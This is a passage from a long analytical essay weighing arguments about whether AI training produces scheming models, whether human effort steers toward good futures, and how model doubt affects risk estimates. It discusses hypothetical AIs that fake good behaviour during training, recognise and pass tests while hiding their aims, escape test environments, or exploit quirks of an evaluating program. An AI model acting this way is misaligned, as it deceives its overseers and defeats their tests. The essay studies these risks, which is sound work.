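In their explanation, each possible setting of the parameters is a point in a space with one dimension for each parameter. A good network's parameters can change a fair amount before it starts getting its training examples wrong, but a bad network starts getting them wrong after even small changes. Good networks therefore occupy regions with more volume, which a search is more likely to hit.

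A small difference in width between regions can make a very large difference in volume. The network for small photographs had 269,722 parameters, so a region 1 percent wider than another in every direction would have more than 10¹¹⁶⁵ times its volume (1.01 raised to the power of 269,722).

Later measurements agree with this picture. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, developed a way to estimate these volumes and found that networks that generalise badly occupy smaller regions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that adding wrongly labelled examples to two sets of images produced networks that occupied noticeably less volume, even when the additions came to about 3 percent of the original data.

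If volume is the explanation, counting can show which outcomes are likely, provided that people count parameter settings rather than functions. Some functions correspond to vastly more parameter settings than others. A setting chosen uniformly at random from those that fit the training data would then usually produce a network that generalises, although a function chosen the same way would almost never do so. Readers who defended counting arguments in the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay argued similarly that simpler functions correspond to more networks, so a count of networks doesn't predict overfitting.

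The parody is therefore a strong objection to arguments that count functions, and to arguments that count goals without saying why training should be equally likely to produce each one. It doesn't show how much of the parameter space corresponds to schemers. The experiments with poisoned networks don't show this either, because they compared good and bad answers to simple questions, and none of those networks could have schemed.

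### Whether an AI has a goal to count

One way to accept the parody and keep the argument about scheming is to adopt Huemer's view that people should apply indifference only to the variable that explains the others. If an AI's goal explains its behaviour, and not the reverse, indifference over goals could be reasonable even though indifference over functions is not. Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's view, and they argue that it wouldn't support the argument about scheming even if it were correct.

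Belrose and Pope call the idea that goals come first *goal realism*. On this view, an AI might have something like a slot for its goal and a separate engine for achieving whatever is in the slot, so replacing the goal would produce an equally capable AI with different aims. They prefer *goal reductionism*, the view that an AI learns many habits suited to different situations and that a "goal" is a convenient summary of the resulting behaviour.

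They don't expect gradient descent to produce a goal slot, partly because an engine that could serve any goal would be inefficient. It would have to keep much knowledge that is useless for its present goal, and it couldn't take shortcuts suited to its actual tasks. Training a whole network for a task also generally works better than assembling it from separate reusable parts.

Another reason is that a component that looks like a goal may not control what the system does. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes several plans for an operation and a second program picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They expect a more thorough search to find plans that exploit quirks of the second program, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room and never operating, rather than ruthless plans, such as blackmailing the hospital's managers into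 cancelling all surgery.

Belrose and Pope also compare goal realism to an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog that snaps at flies also snaps at small black dots, and where most dots are flies, both descriptions fit the frog equally well. Fodor thought this was a problem for the theory of natural selection, because the theory couldn't determine whether frogs had been selected to snap at flies or at dots. Belrose and Pope reply that there is no exact goal inside the frog to find. Evolution only had to produce a frog that behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet, which is easier than giving it an exact goal, and they think the same is true of gradient descent.

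Carlsmith answered that people's goals do explain their behaviour. For example, he might buy a plane ticket because he wants to go to New York and has worked out that a flight would get him there. An AI that plans as well as a person would have goals in this sense, whatever the ultimate nature of goals. He agreed that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AIs had goals only in a weaker sense.

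Belrose and Pope's argument makes it hard to defend spreading probability evenly over possible goals, because a system made up of many learned habits has no separate goal that could have been picked at random. The argument doesn't rule out habits that together amount to scheming, and Belrose and Pope accept that it is still a major open question which habits will prevail in unfamiliar situations.

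### What people should have expected

Belrose and Pope apply the parody to the hazy argument too. A network can overfit in many ways and still get a high training score, so by the same reasoning people should once have taken overfitting seriously, yet networks generalise.

Carlsmith agrees that people should have taken the possibility of overfitting seriously. He thinks it would have been reasonable to give it a substantial probability before anyone had trained a large network. Overfitting didn't happen, but that doesn't make the earlier estimate a mistake.

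Carlsmith returns to Bob, who now lives in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Spreading credence evenly over restaurants gives Chinese food a probability of about 91 percent, while spreading it evenly over cuisines gives 33 percent. Carlsmith doesn't choose between the two methods, but he thinks the probability should be substantial.

Bob's city also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and last week he played golf. He chose golf even though there are more cinemas, but Carlsmith doubts that this is much evidence about Bob's dinner. If Bob had sought out Mexican food in another city full of Chinese restaurants, that would be better evidence. Similarly, the ability of networks to generalise is evidence against scheming only if whatever makes them generalise also works against schemers.

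Carlsmith also asks what his critics would use instead of indifference. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and nobody has further evidence, almost everyone would give each resident a probability of about 1 in 1,000, even though no one designed the town to make residents equally likely to be murderers, as manufacturers design dice to make each face equally likely. A critic who accepts this estimate but rejects the one about schemers has to explain why the two cases differ.

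A critic could point out that goals have no natural units, whereas residents are separate people of roughly the same kind and nobody disputes how to count them. This weakens the case for any particular number but gives no reason for a very low one.

### Giving simpler goals more weight

A defender of counting can also weight outcomes unequally. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, several readers favoured weighting each goal by its simplicity. A common rule gives a weight of 2⁻ᵏ to a goal that takes k bits to specify. The same weighting applied to functions doesn't predict overfitting, because the rule for adding two numbers takes far fewer bits to specify than a list of 100 million arbitrary answers.

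Simplicity may still work against people. Suppose one goal would be good for humanity and takes 30 bits to specify, while 1,000 other goals would be bad and take 20 bits each. The bad goals together are then about a million times as likely as the good one:

(1,000 × 2⁻²⁰) ÷ 2⁻³⁰ = 1,024,000

If the good goal takes only 10 bits to specify, its probability rises to about 51 percent. The number of bad goals is the same in both cases, so the probability depends almost entirely on how many bits an AI needs to specify a goal that suits people.

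One reason to expect a small number, according to Carlsmith, is that a capable AI already has to understand concepts such as honesty, so training only has to point to one of them. He estimates that representing such a concept takes at most a millionth of the parameters of a very large model, while a schemer might use about a thousandth of its computation on the reasoning behind its decision to play along. These are toy figures, but they are part of why he thinks scheming takes more of an AI's resources than it saves through a simpler goal.

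One of the readers replied that an AI powerful enough to be dangerous must already be able to plan and deceive, so the difficulty of acquiring those abilities is no evidence against scheming. The reply is right about acquiring the abilities, but a schemer also has to use them during training, and Carlsmith's estimate is about the extra reasoning that requires.

Another reader asked what counting adds when some possibilities have more weight than others. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet people can be very confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Someone replied that one can always multiply the number of possibilities by their weights. That is correct, but the weights then have to be justified, and "most goals are bad" doesn't justify them.

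### Right answers and intended aims

When researchers say a network generalises, they usually mean it does well on new questions from the same source as the training questions. A developer who wants an AI to have a particular aim needs more than this.

A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay described an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an AI on a video game with a coin that was always at the right edge of the level. The AI learned to go right rather than to get the coin. On new levels with the coin in its usual place, both aims lead to the same behaviour, so nobody could have told from a perfect score which one the AI had learned.

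The experiment is also somewhat reassuring, because placing the coin randomly in just a couple of percent of training runs was enough to correct the problem. The AI learned the intended rule, although countless strange ones would also have fitted those runs. But the researchers knew which mistake to look for and could see where the AI went, and developers of a more capable AI may have neither advantage.

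Scheming is harder to detect because a competent schemer deliberately gives the right answers in tests, so people should expect high accuracy on new data from both an honest AI and a schemer. Carlsmith therefore asks Belrose and Pope what property training favours and schemers lack. The property can't simply be consistent behaviour on old and new data, because a schemer pursues the same goal on both.

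Belrose and Pope suggest two reasons the selection process might not favour schemers. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a subtle clue that it could escape. They also argue that networks work like collections of shallow networks, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming needs. They discuss both points only briefly, but because these are claims about the selection process, evidence could show whether they are right without anyone counting goals.

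### Counting the ways of counting

By 2026 the dispute had shifted to what should be counted. Critics compared this choice to choosing a map projection. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map, and safe AIs may look rarer or more common depending on whether people count goals, programs or parameter settings. Like "a random chord" in Bertrand's paradox, "a random AI" has no definite meaning unless someone specifies how it is produced.

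Defenders of counting replied that the choice of how to count makes little difference, because on almost any way of counting, AIs that care about human happiness make up a tiny share of possible AIs, unless someone adds a lot of specific information to favour them. Critics objected that this is itself a counting argument, applied to ways of counting. It treats them as if one were drawn at random, but an AI's goals come from one particular process.

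The critics are right about the logic, but the defenders have a point about information, since there is no obvious reason why a process unrelated to people would favour their interests. Training weakens the defenders' argument, however, because it adds a lot of specific information. As Gyges points out, an untrained network with random parameters produces nothing useful, and developers build capable AIs from data people wrote and objectives people chose.

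Training on human data doesn't guarantee good goals, because people have also written about cruel and destructive ones. Gyges accepts that many values concerning humans are bad for humans. Still, information about people makes it much easier for training to find goals that concern people, and counting every possibility as equally likely ignores this.

Suppose someone puts the chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹, but thinks training on human writing raises it to 20 percent and further training raises it to 50 percent. The starting figure could be wrong by thousands of zeros without affecting the final estimate, which comes almost entirely from their beliefs about training.

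Gyges goes further and calls MIRI's whole case a counting argument, quoting a passage by Yudkowsky about minds that can be described in a trillion bits or less. Yudkowsky wrote that there are so many of these minds that a claim that at least one has some property gets 2 to the trillionth power chances to be true. That is a good reason to think a dangerous mind is possible, but it doesn't show that one is likely. However, Gyges overlooks MIRI's argument that training will produce unreliable substitutes for the intended goals, as natural selection did in humans. This argument is about how training selects minds. It may be wrong, but it doesn't assume that every possible mind is equally likely.

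Rejecting the count of possible outcomes doesn't justify a probability of one half. An AI that spends all its time building anime cat-girls is possible, but hardly anyone would give it even odds. Some critics of the count would rather give no probability at all. Defenders of single probabilities try to rule out that option by offering these critics bets.

### Learning from trained systems

Belrose and Pope concluded in their 2024 essay that the chance of scheming emerging by itself in future AIs is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Carlsmith's estimate, for a narrower class of AIs, was about 25 percent. A larger or more careful count of possible goals wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because they disagree about what training favours. Observing the AIs that training produces could help.

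If testers caught an AI hiding what it does or breaking out of a test environment, they would know that training can produce such behaviour, and a good record on ordinary tests would be less reassuring. They wouldn't know that the AI was scheming, because, as Carlsmith points out, an AI that only wants a high score on its current task might also fake good behaviour, or even escape, to get that score. To show scheming, the testers would need evidence that the AI wanted power for later use.

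Clean results are even harder to interpret. Suppose someone starts with Carlsmith's 25 percent and gives an AI a test that honest AIs always pass. If half of all schemers would fail it, a pass lowers the probability of scheming to

(0.25 × 0.5) ÷ (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1) ≈ 0.14

or about 14 percent. If schemers are good at recognising tests and only 5 percent of them would fail, a pass lowers it only to 24 percent. Repeating the test helps little if the same schemers recognise it every time.

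Better methods of training raise a similar problem. If developers train an AI against deception and then catch it deceiving them less often, it may have become more honest or better at avoiding detection. If researchers could read an AI's aims from its internal workings, they wouldn't have to rely on behaviour, which a schemer can fake. Even then, results for today's AIs might not hold for more powerful ones, which Carlsmith thinks are more likely to scheme because they may be better placed to escape or take over.

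## Whether human intentions steer toward good outcomes

Human effort is the most obvious selection process that might favour good futures, because people want things to go well and work toward that. In the example with twenty questions, even odds of a good outcome required nine bits of steering, which people might supply.

William MacAskill's main argument for optimism in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) is that people sometimes do good things simply because they are good, but rarely do bad things simply because they are bad. Even the people behind the worst atrocities usually wanted something else, such as power. He concludes that the best possible future, "eutopia", is much more likely than the worst, "anti-eutopia". *On the prospects of longtermism* (Persson and Savulescu, 2024) sets out this argument before criticising it. According to *Trish's shortform*, MacAskill contrasted altruists,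 who will systematically pursue what is good, with the very few sadists who will systematically pursue what is bad, in an 80,000 Hours podcast.

MacAskill also thinks the worst future would be much worse than the best would be good, because the worst experiences are more intense than the best ones. If the worst future were 20 times as bad as the best is good, and those were the only two possibilities, the expected value would be positive only if the best future were more than 20 times as likely as the worst.

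Nearly all the probability may lie between the extremes of eutopia and anti-eutopia. If eutopia has a probability of 5 percent and anti-eutopia 0.1 percent, eutopia is 50 times as likely, but the chance of a good future could still be anything from 5 to 99.9 percent. Persson and Savulescu similarly object that a moderately bad future might be the most likely outcome.

The asymmetry also describes only people as they are now, and later generations may be able to alter their own minds. Suppose they made themselves less fearful and became more impulsive as a side effect. These more impulsive people would choose the next alteration, and after many rounds their motives might be nothing like ours. The asymmetry is therefore weaker evidence about the more distant future, though this is no reason to expect cruelty.

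### Harm that nobody wanted

Persson and Savulescu accept that people rarely want to do harm, but they think harm is much easier to do than good. A living body or an ecosystem works only if many parts work together, so damage to one part can ruin the whole. Almost anyone with a car could kill many people in a crowd today, but hardly anyone could save as many. People have built weapons that could kill billions, but no device that could do as much good.

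People also care most about themselves and those close to them, so they may accept large harms to strangers for small benefits. Few people want to damage the environment, for example, but people damage it as a side effect of producing and buying things. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900. People now slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, according to Forethought, because they want to eat chicken, not because they want chickens to suffer.

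Persson and Savulescu add that accidents will mostly make things worse, because things can go badly in many more ways than they can go well. This counting argument is more convincing here than for AI training, since by definition nobody selects the effects of an accident. But many unplanned effects are not accidents in this sense. Adam Smith's baker bakes to earn money and feeds the town as a result, and people keep up arrangements like this because both sides gain.

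MacAskill's defenders have a good reply about harmful by-products, which is that nobody wants them for their own sake. Someone who buys cheap chicken would lose nothing if an equally cheap and tasty substitute replaced it. As technology makes harms cheaper to avoid, even a mild preference for avoiding them should be enough to make people switch. A minority who care strongly could also pay everyone else to change, for instance by paying shops to discount alternatives to meat. Buying off people who wanted the suffering itself would be much harder.

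The record so far is mixed. Meat consumption has risen enormously as the world has grown richer, so wealth has increased this by-product instead of removing it. The reply also requires somebody to notice the harm while it can still be undone. Chickens can't campaign for their own rights as enslaved people and women did, and developers might design conscious digital workers never to complain. A cheap remedy is no use if it is discovered after a by-product has ended civilisation.

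### Whether most people would come to aim at the good

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought assume that only a narrow range of possible futures is near-best and ask whether people would reach one anyway. This could happen if most people with power formed an accurate view of what is good and acted on it. They would have to want whatever is best, even if it differed from what they now favour. Someone who wants to help the poor, and would carry on unchanged after learning that something else mattered more, would not meet this condition.

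A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay expected this kind of agreement. They thought even a world dictator would have a good chance of working out what is best and doing it. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider widespread agreement unlikely, even if nothing else goes wrong, but they give no probability.

People agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any goal. That agreement may end once technology lets people pursue their final goals directly. Someone who values only pleasure might then want a life of undifferentiated bliss, which would look like a disaster to someone who values satisfying a wide range of preferences.

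People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more, just as two people who set out from the same spot are close together after 10 metres but may be far apart after 100 miles. In a footnote to Forethought's collected edition of the essays, Moorhouse and MacAskill model reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart. The model leaves out any pull toward the truth, and optimists and pessimists disagree about whether there is one.

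Advanced AI might steer people toward good outcomes by correcting their factual and logical mistakes. But people may choose AI advisers that share their outlook, as politicians do with human ones, or ignore advice they dislike. Great wealth might make people more generous once they have everything they want for themselves, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt this too. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. They give away roughly $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. With more advanced technology, they could also find new things to want, such as owning galaxies as collector's items.

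The main argument against expecting moral agreement is a dilemma. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, the correct view will probably seem strange to most people, who may not want to learn it or act on it. If there are no such facts, nothing leads people who start with different views to the same one. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently.

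This argument is strong for near-best futures, because under the small-target view a single remaining disagreement can eliminate most of the value. It is much weaker for decent futures, because people don't need to settle which experiences are best to prevent wars and famines. The limited agreement they already have may be enough for that.

### Trade between people with different values

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most likely route to a near-best future is one where only some people, perhaps as few as one in a million, aim at what is good and trade with the rest. Through trade, a millionaire who loves Roman coins can acquire most of the coins that show Julius Caesar while owning a tiny share of the world's wealth, because few other people want them as much.

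Groups could trade whole regions of space in the same way. If most people want a pleasant society in the Milky Way, and a minority wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it is, the minority could take the other galaxies, and each group would get nearly everything it wants. Groups might also share resources, as when people who value bliss and people who value wisdom create beings who have both. Superintelligent AI could help by finding such deals and making contracts impossible to break.

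Trade works less well between groups with linear preferences, for whom twice the resources are always twice as valuable. Each group then wants every galaxy for its own purpose. Similar values don't necessarily help, since two groups that both value worship, but of different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that people with altruistic preferences will be about ten times as common among those with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. If 1 person in 1,000 is altruistic, altruists would make up about 1 in 100 of this group, who are the people competing for the galaxies. With equal wealth and no useful trades, altruists would control about 1 percent of what the group owns, and they might still disagree among themselves.

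### Threats and other obstacles

Groups that can bargain can also make threats. A group that doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless people who do care hand over resources. If those people refuse and the group carries out its threat, it deliberately causes harm that it chose because others would hate it. MacAskill's asymmetry gives little protection here, because a group that wants resources and not suffering still has a reason to create whatever the people it threatens consider worst.

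Suppose people put a share t of all resources into carrying out threats and use the rest perfectly, and each unit of bad counts w times as much as a unit of good. The value of the future, as a fraction of the best, is

(1 − t) − w × t

MacAskill tentatively estimates that bad things should count 4 to 10 times as much as good ones. At a weight of 10, a future that is 1 percent bad and otherwise good is worth 0.89, where 1 is a wholly good future. If 5 percent is bad, the future is worth 0.45, which is no longer mostly great, and at 10 percent it is worse than nothing. Threats do damage even if nobody carries them out, because people with good values may be less willing to make them and could lose most of their resources to people who do.

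How much trade and threats matter depends on which view of value is correct. The table shows whether Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade would produce a mostly-great future, assuming that some people aim at the good and nothing else stops them.

| How value works | If groups carry out some threats | If nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on value, bad subtracted from good first, bad not much weightier | Likely | Likely |
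| Limit on value, bad subtracted from good first, bad much weightier | Unlikely | Likely |
| Limit on value, good and bad totalled separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| No limit on value | Unlikely, unless other groups can share the same resources | Unlikely, with the same exception |

Other obstacles could prevent both agreement and trade. Competition might shape the future without anyone choosing it, false ideas might spread because they are catchy, or an early decision might bind everyone who comes later. A majority could also ban what a minority values most. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, compare this to laws against psychedelic drugs, which someone who values only pleasure might see as a ban on some of the best possible experiences.

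Concentrated power is a particular threat to the good outcomes that trade could produce. Suppose 1 percent of people have the right values, and 1 percent of the world's power is enough to obtain through trade nearly everything those values require. A near-best future is then almost certain if everyone has equal power, but has only a 1 percent chance if one person chosen at random holds all of it. In practice the chance may be even lower, because people who seek power probably have worse values than average.

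These arguments changed MacAskill's estimate. In *What We Owe the Future* he put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 percent of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10 percent after meeting some of the arguments, then settled on 5 to 10 percent after studying them more closely. His estimate therefore rose at least fivefold but is still far below one half. If no surviving future is worse than nothing, an expected value of 10 percent means the chance of a mostly-great future is at most 20 percent, by the same arithmetic as for near-best futures.

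### Feedback and repair

People can also steer without knowing where they are going, by correcting mistakes as they appear. Humanity would die out if everyone stopped eating, but nobody worries about this because hunger warns people in time. Civilisation also has many people who can rebuild what breaks. Mosquitoes similarly reproduce and replace their losses, so people have found them very hard to wipe out, even though they are complicated. This weakens the argument that civilisation is fragile in the way a watch is, whose parts tell the time in only a few arrangements.

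Learning from mistakes can make a recurring danger much less serious. Suppose a kind of disaster has a 1 percent chance of ending civilisation each time it happens. If nobody learns anything, the chance of surviving 100 such disasters is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If people halve the risk after each one, the chance of surviving them all is about 98 percent, however many there are.

Trial and error doesn't help with a danger that allows no second try. If the first disaster of some kind has a 50 percent chance of ending civilisation, lessons learned afterwards can't raise the chance of surviving it. Animals evolved immune systems because infections were common and often survivable, and animals with better defences left more descendants. A danger that could end civilisation may meet none of these conditions. A government that prepares for it may fall behind rivals that spend the money on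 growth or weapons, and because there is only one global civilisation, there would be no survivors elsewhere to copy defences that worked. People may cope well with most dangers and still fail if a few are of this kind.

Foresight can partly replace experience. Governments agreed to phase out CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although the problem was global and long-term. Preparing for common dangers can also help with rare ones. For example, defences against ordinary epidemics are useful in a much worse one. Some people hope that a serious but survivable accident with AI will prompt precautions before anyone builds a system that could end civilisation. These responses all require some warning and a remedy that people are willing to pay for. Governments had both with CFCs, so that agreement is weak evidence about dangers that are sudden or expensive to prevent.

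### What steering has to achieve

Society can steer toward good outcomes without a detailed picture of the best future. MacAskill uses the word *viatopia* for a state from which society can guide itself toward near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. It would probably have a low risk of catastrophe, room for many moral views, and careful ways of making major decisions. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader who expects humanity to miss a near-best future anyway would concentrate on improving society so that it reliably moves toward better conditions.

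But steering can also go wrong. Suppose the future would be good with probability s if nobody steered. Deliberate efforts secure a good future with probability q, ruin it with probability r, and otherwise make no difference. The chance of a good outcome is then

q + (1 − q − r) × s

This is higher than s only if q ÷ r is greater than s ÷ (1 − s).

The chance s of reaching a near-best future with nobody steering may be tiny. If it is 1/1,024, as in the example with twenty questions, efforts that fail disastrously 1,000 times as often as they succeed still improve the odds slightly, because a disastrous failure removes only that small chance. By contrast, if humanity would have a 90 percent chance of surviving with nobody steering, efforts improve the odds only if they are more than nine times as likely to secure survival as to prevent it. Building weapons for protection could fail to meet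 that condition.

Improving on a very small chance is also much easier than reaching even odds. When s is 1/1,024, the chance of a good outcome is one half only if q is almost exactly one half. So someone who gives a near-best future even odds because people mean well is claiming that people's efforts will succeed about half the time.

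## What doubt about a model does to its estimate

A forecaster may have a detailed model of what AI training favours, or of how often human efforts succeed, and still suspect that the model is wrong. The usual way to allow for this is to average two probabilities:

P = (1 − w) × m + w × f

Here m is the model's estimate, and w is the chance that the model is wrong. The *fallback estimate*, f, is the probability the forecaster would give if the model turned out to be wrong. As w rises from 0 to 1, the overall probability P moves from m to f.

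Suppose w is 0.2. The table shows what happens to a very high and a very low estimate of the risk of disaster.

| Model's estimate | Result with a fallback of 0.5 | Result with a fallback of 0.01 | Result with a fallback of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.892 | 0.794 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.108 | 0.010 | 0.206 |

All six results come from the same amount of doubt. Doubt moves an estimate toward the fallback, which is one half only if the forecaster has a reason to choose that number, such as indifference between a good and a bad outcome. A critic who objects that a forecast is too confident therefore also has to say what the forecaster should believe if the model is wrong.

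Even strong doubt can have a limited effect. If the fallback is 0.5, doubt cannot lower an estimate of 0.99 below one half. Even with a fallback of 0.01, the forecaster would have to be 91 percent sure that the model is wrong for the estimate to fall from 0.99 to 0.10.

The fallback may also differ from what the forecaster believed before building the model. Suppose an engineer predicts that a sagging bridge will collapse because one of its cables has rusted. If the cable turns out to be sound, the engineer's model is wrong, but something else must be making the bridge sag.

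### Very small estimates

Doubt can make an enormous difference when a model gives a tiny probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagined a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is

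0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

The chance that the report has a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, from a statistical model of biomedical research, that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

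Mistakes can enter through the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age, at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody in his day knew that radioactive decay heats it from within. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb was about twice as powerful as the top of their predicted range. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

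The main example in *Probing the Improbable* is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One worry was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider might create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the planet into strange matter too. Physicists put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation, based on how often similar collisions happen naturally in space. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

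Finding a flaw in a safety argument doesn't always reveal a greater danger. The safety case for this collider relied partly on the fact that the Earth and the stars had survived such collisions so far. That reasoning was flawed because people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived, however rare such planets were. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the problem in 2005, five years after the collider started running. Their corrected estimate put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original figure.

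Physicists first argued that any black holes produced by the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva would quickly evaporate. If that was wrong, the black holes should also be unable to shed their electric charge, and natural ones would then have already done visible damage. If that was wrong too, the survival of very dense stars showed that black holes would grow too slowly to matter. Each later argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails, so w becomes smaller.

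Ord and colleagues still thought the safety report left too much doubt. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least 6.5 billion people at the time, so if society would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw in the safety argument was 1 in 10,000, the collider was acceptable only if the chance of disaster given a flaw was below 0.15 percent. They said that nobody really knew this chance, and that anyone who set it so low needed an argument.

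A physicist could answer that 0.15 percent is very high for a disaster that no accepted theory predicts. Justifying a low fallback is a separate problem, but even an extremely low one leaves some doubt. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who had worked on the black-hole analysis, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw and a fallback of one in a billion, the overall probability would be about 10⁻¹³, which is 10²⁷ times higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

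A tiny probability can be reliable even when the model behind it is in doubt. Someone with one of ten million lottery tickets might suspect that the draw is rigged, but they have no reason to think a cheat would favour their ticket. Their chance of winning a rigged draw is therefore also one in ten million, so the doubt doesn't change their estimate. Ord and colleagues make a related point about dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

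Doubt usually raises a tiny estimate because almost any fallback is higher. For the same reason, it usually lowers an estimate very close to 1. Neither rule helps much with AI because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out. If a model gives 10 percent, doubt could move the estimate either way. Ord and colleagues note that a small chance of error hardly changes such an estimate, but few people would say their model of advanced AI has only a small chance of being wrong. With w at 0.5, the 10 percent estimate becomes 30 percent if the fallback is one half and 5.5 percent if the fallback is 1 percent.

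### Whether surprises would make things better

In *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, the AI safety researcher Langosco describes a disagreement between Alice and Bob. Alice gives disaster a high probability because every plausible scenario she can think of ends with an AI takeover. Bob replies that people are bad at predicting new technology, so her estimate is overconfident and should be much lower.

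Langosco has seen someone at 0.5 percent use Bob's argument against someone at about 10 percent and, on a separate occasion, someone at 10 percent use it against someone at 90 percent. The argument works equally well against 10 and 90 percent, so it doesn't determine where Alice should stop lowering her estimate. Langosco points out that it gives no reason to cap her confidence at about 80 percent rather than at 1 percent or 0.1 percent. In the formula, Bob has argued for a large w but hasn't given a value for f.

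To choose a fallback, Alice and Bob have to decide what usually happens when people don't fully understand what they are doing. In what Langosco calls a *default-success* scenario, such as a commercial flight, accidents are rare because decades of engineering have made the system safe, and a crash usually requires several independent failures. In a *default-failure* scenario, such as running a complicated program for the first time, something nearly always goes wrong, and fixing one bug doesn't help if another is enough to crash the program.

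Langosco expects failure by default when people try something for the first time or when a competent opponent is trying to break the system, and thinks that building an AI smarter than humans meets both conditions. In such cases, uncertainty is bad news. For example, a head of security who believes the company's computers are insecure would not be reassured to hear that nobody there fully understands the system.

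This explains how the forecaster in Langosco's example could lower an estimate of disaster only from 0.99 to 0.90. That forecaster thinks the model is almost certainly wrong, but that most surprises would make things worse. If w is 0.9, a final estimate of 0.90 implies a fallback of 0.89. Someone who trusted the model much more, with a w of 0.1, would need a fallback of only 0.09 to reach the same estimate.

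Langosco bases the reduction to 0.90 on more than uncertainty, listing surprises that would help, such as regulation that delays advanced AI by about ten years, or faster progress in understanding how networks work. No single surprise of this kind is likely, but the forecaster thinks they add up to about a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. Langosco admits that this adjustment is sketchy and that a different one could be just as reasonable.

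Langosco also argues that 90 percent is not a much bolder estimate than 10 percent, because the starting probability that any new technology will cause extinction is close to zero. The odds support this, since raising a probability from 0.1 to 10 percent takes evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by 111, while going from 10 to 90 percent requires multiplying them by only 81. So a critic who estimates 10 percent already trusts arguments about AI a great deal. But this doesn't show that the evidence needed to go from 10 to 90 percent exists.

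Readers of the post objected that assuming failure by default already relies on a model. One said it requires the standard picture, in which an accident produces a superintelligence with a more or less random goal, and that sceptics dispute this picture. Langosco agreed that nobody should assume failure by default without reasons specific to AI, and said the post alone shouldn't convince a sceptic that the risk is high.

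Another reader compared the danger from AI to a huge bomb made from a highly reactive chemical that nobody has yet produced. The bomb might never be a threat, even if it would be hard to defuse, because the chemical might be impossible to manufacture or store, or might not react at all. Similarly, AI with godlike abilities might be impossible, or very capable AI might be easy to align with human interests.

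These objections show that a single fallback can hide an important distinction. Alice might be wrong about a detail, such as how the first dangerous AI will work, and still be right to expect a disaster. Or she might be wrong about a premise that the danger depends on. Suppose her model gives 0.99, her fallback is 0.95 if she is wrong about details, and it is 0.01 if she is wrong about a premise. If the chances of these errors are 30 and 10 percent, her overall probability is

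0.6 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.88

If the chances are 10 and 30 percent instead, the result is 0.69, even though her model still has a 40 percent chance of being wrong. Bob can therefore do more to change her mind by challenging a particular premise than by reminding her how often forecasters fail.

### Arguments with many steps

Critics often add that the case for disaster has many steps and that every one has to be right. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) sets out such an argument in six premises about what will happen by 2070. Its "APS systems" are AIs that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or persuasion. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

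| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build APS systems and afford to do so | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% |
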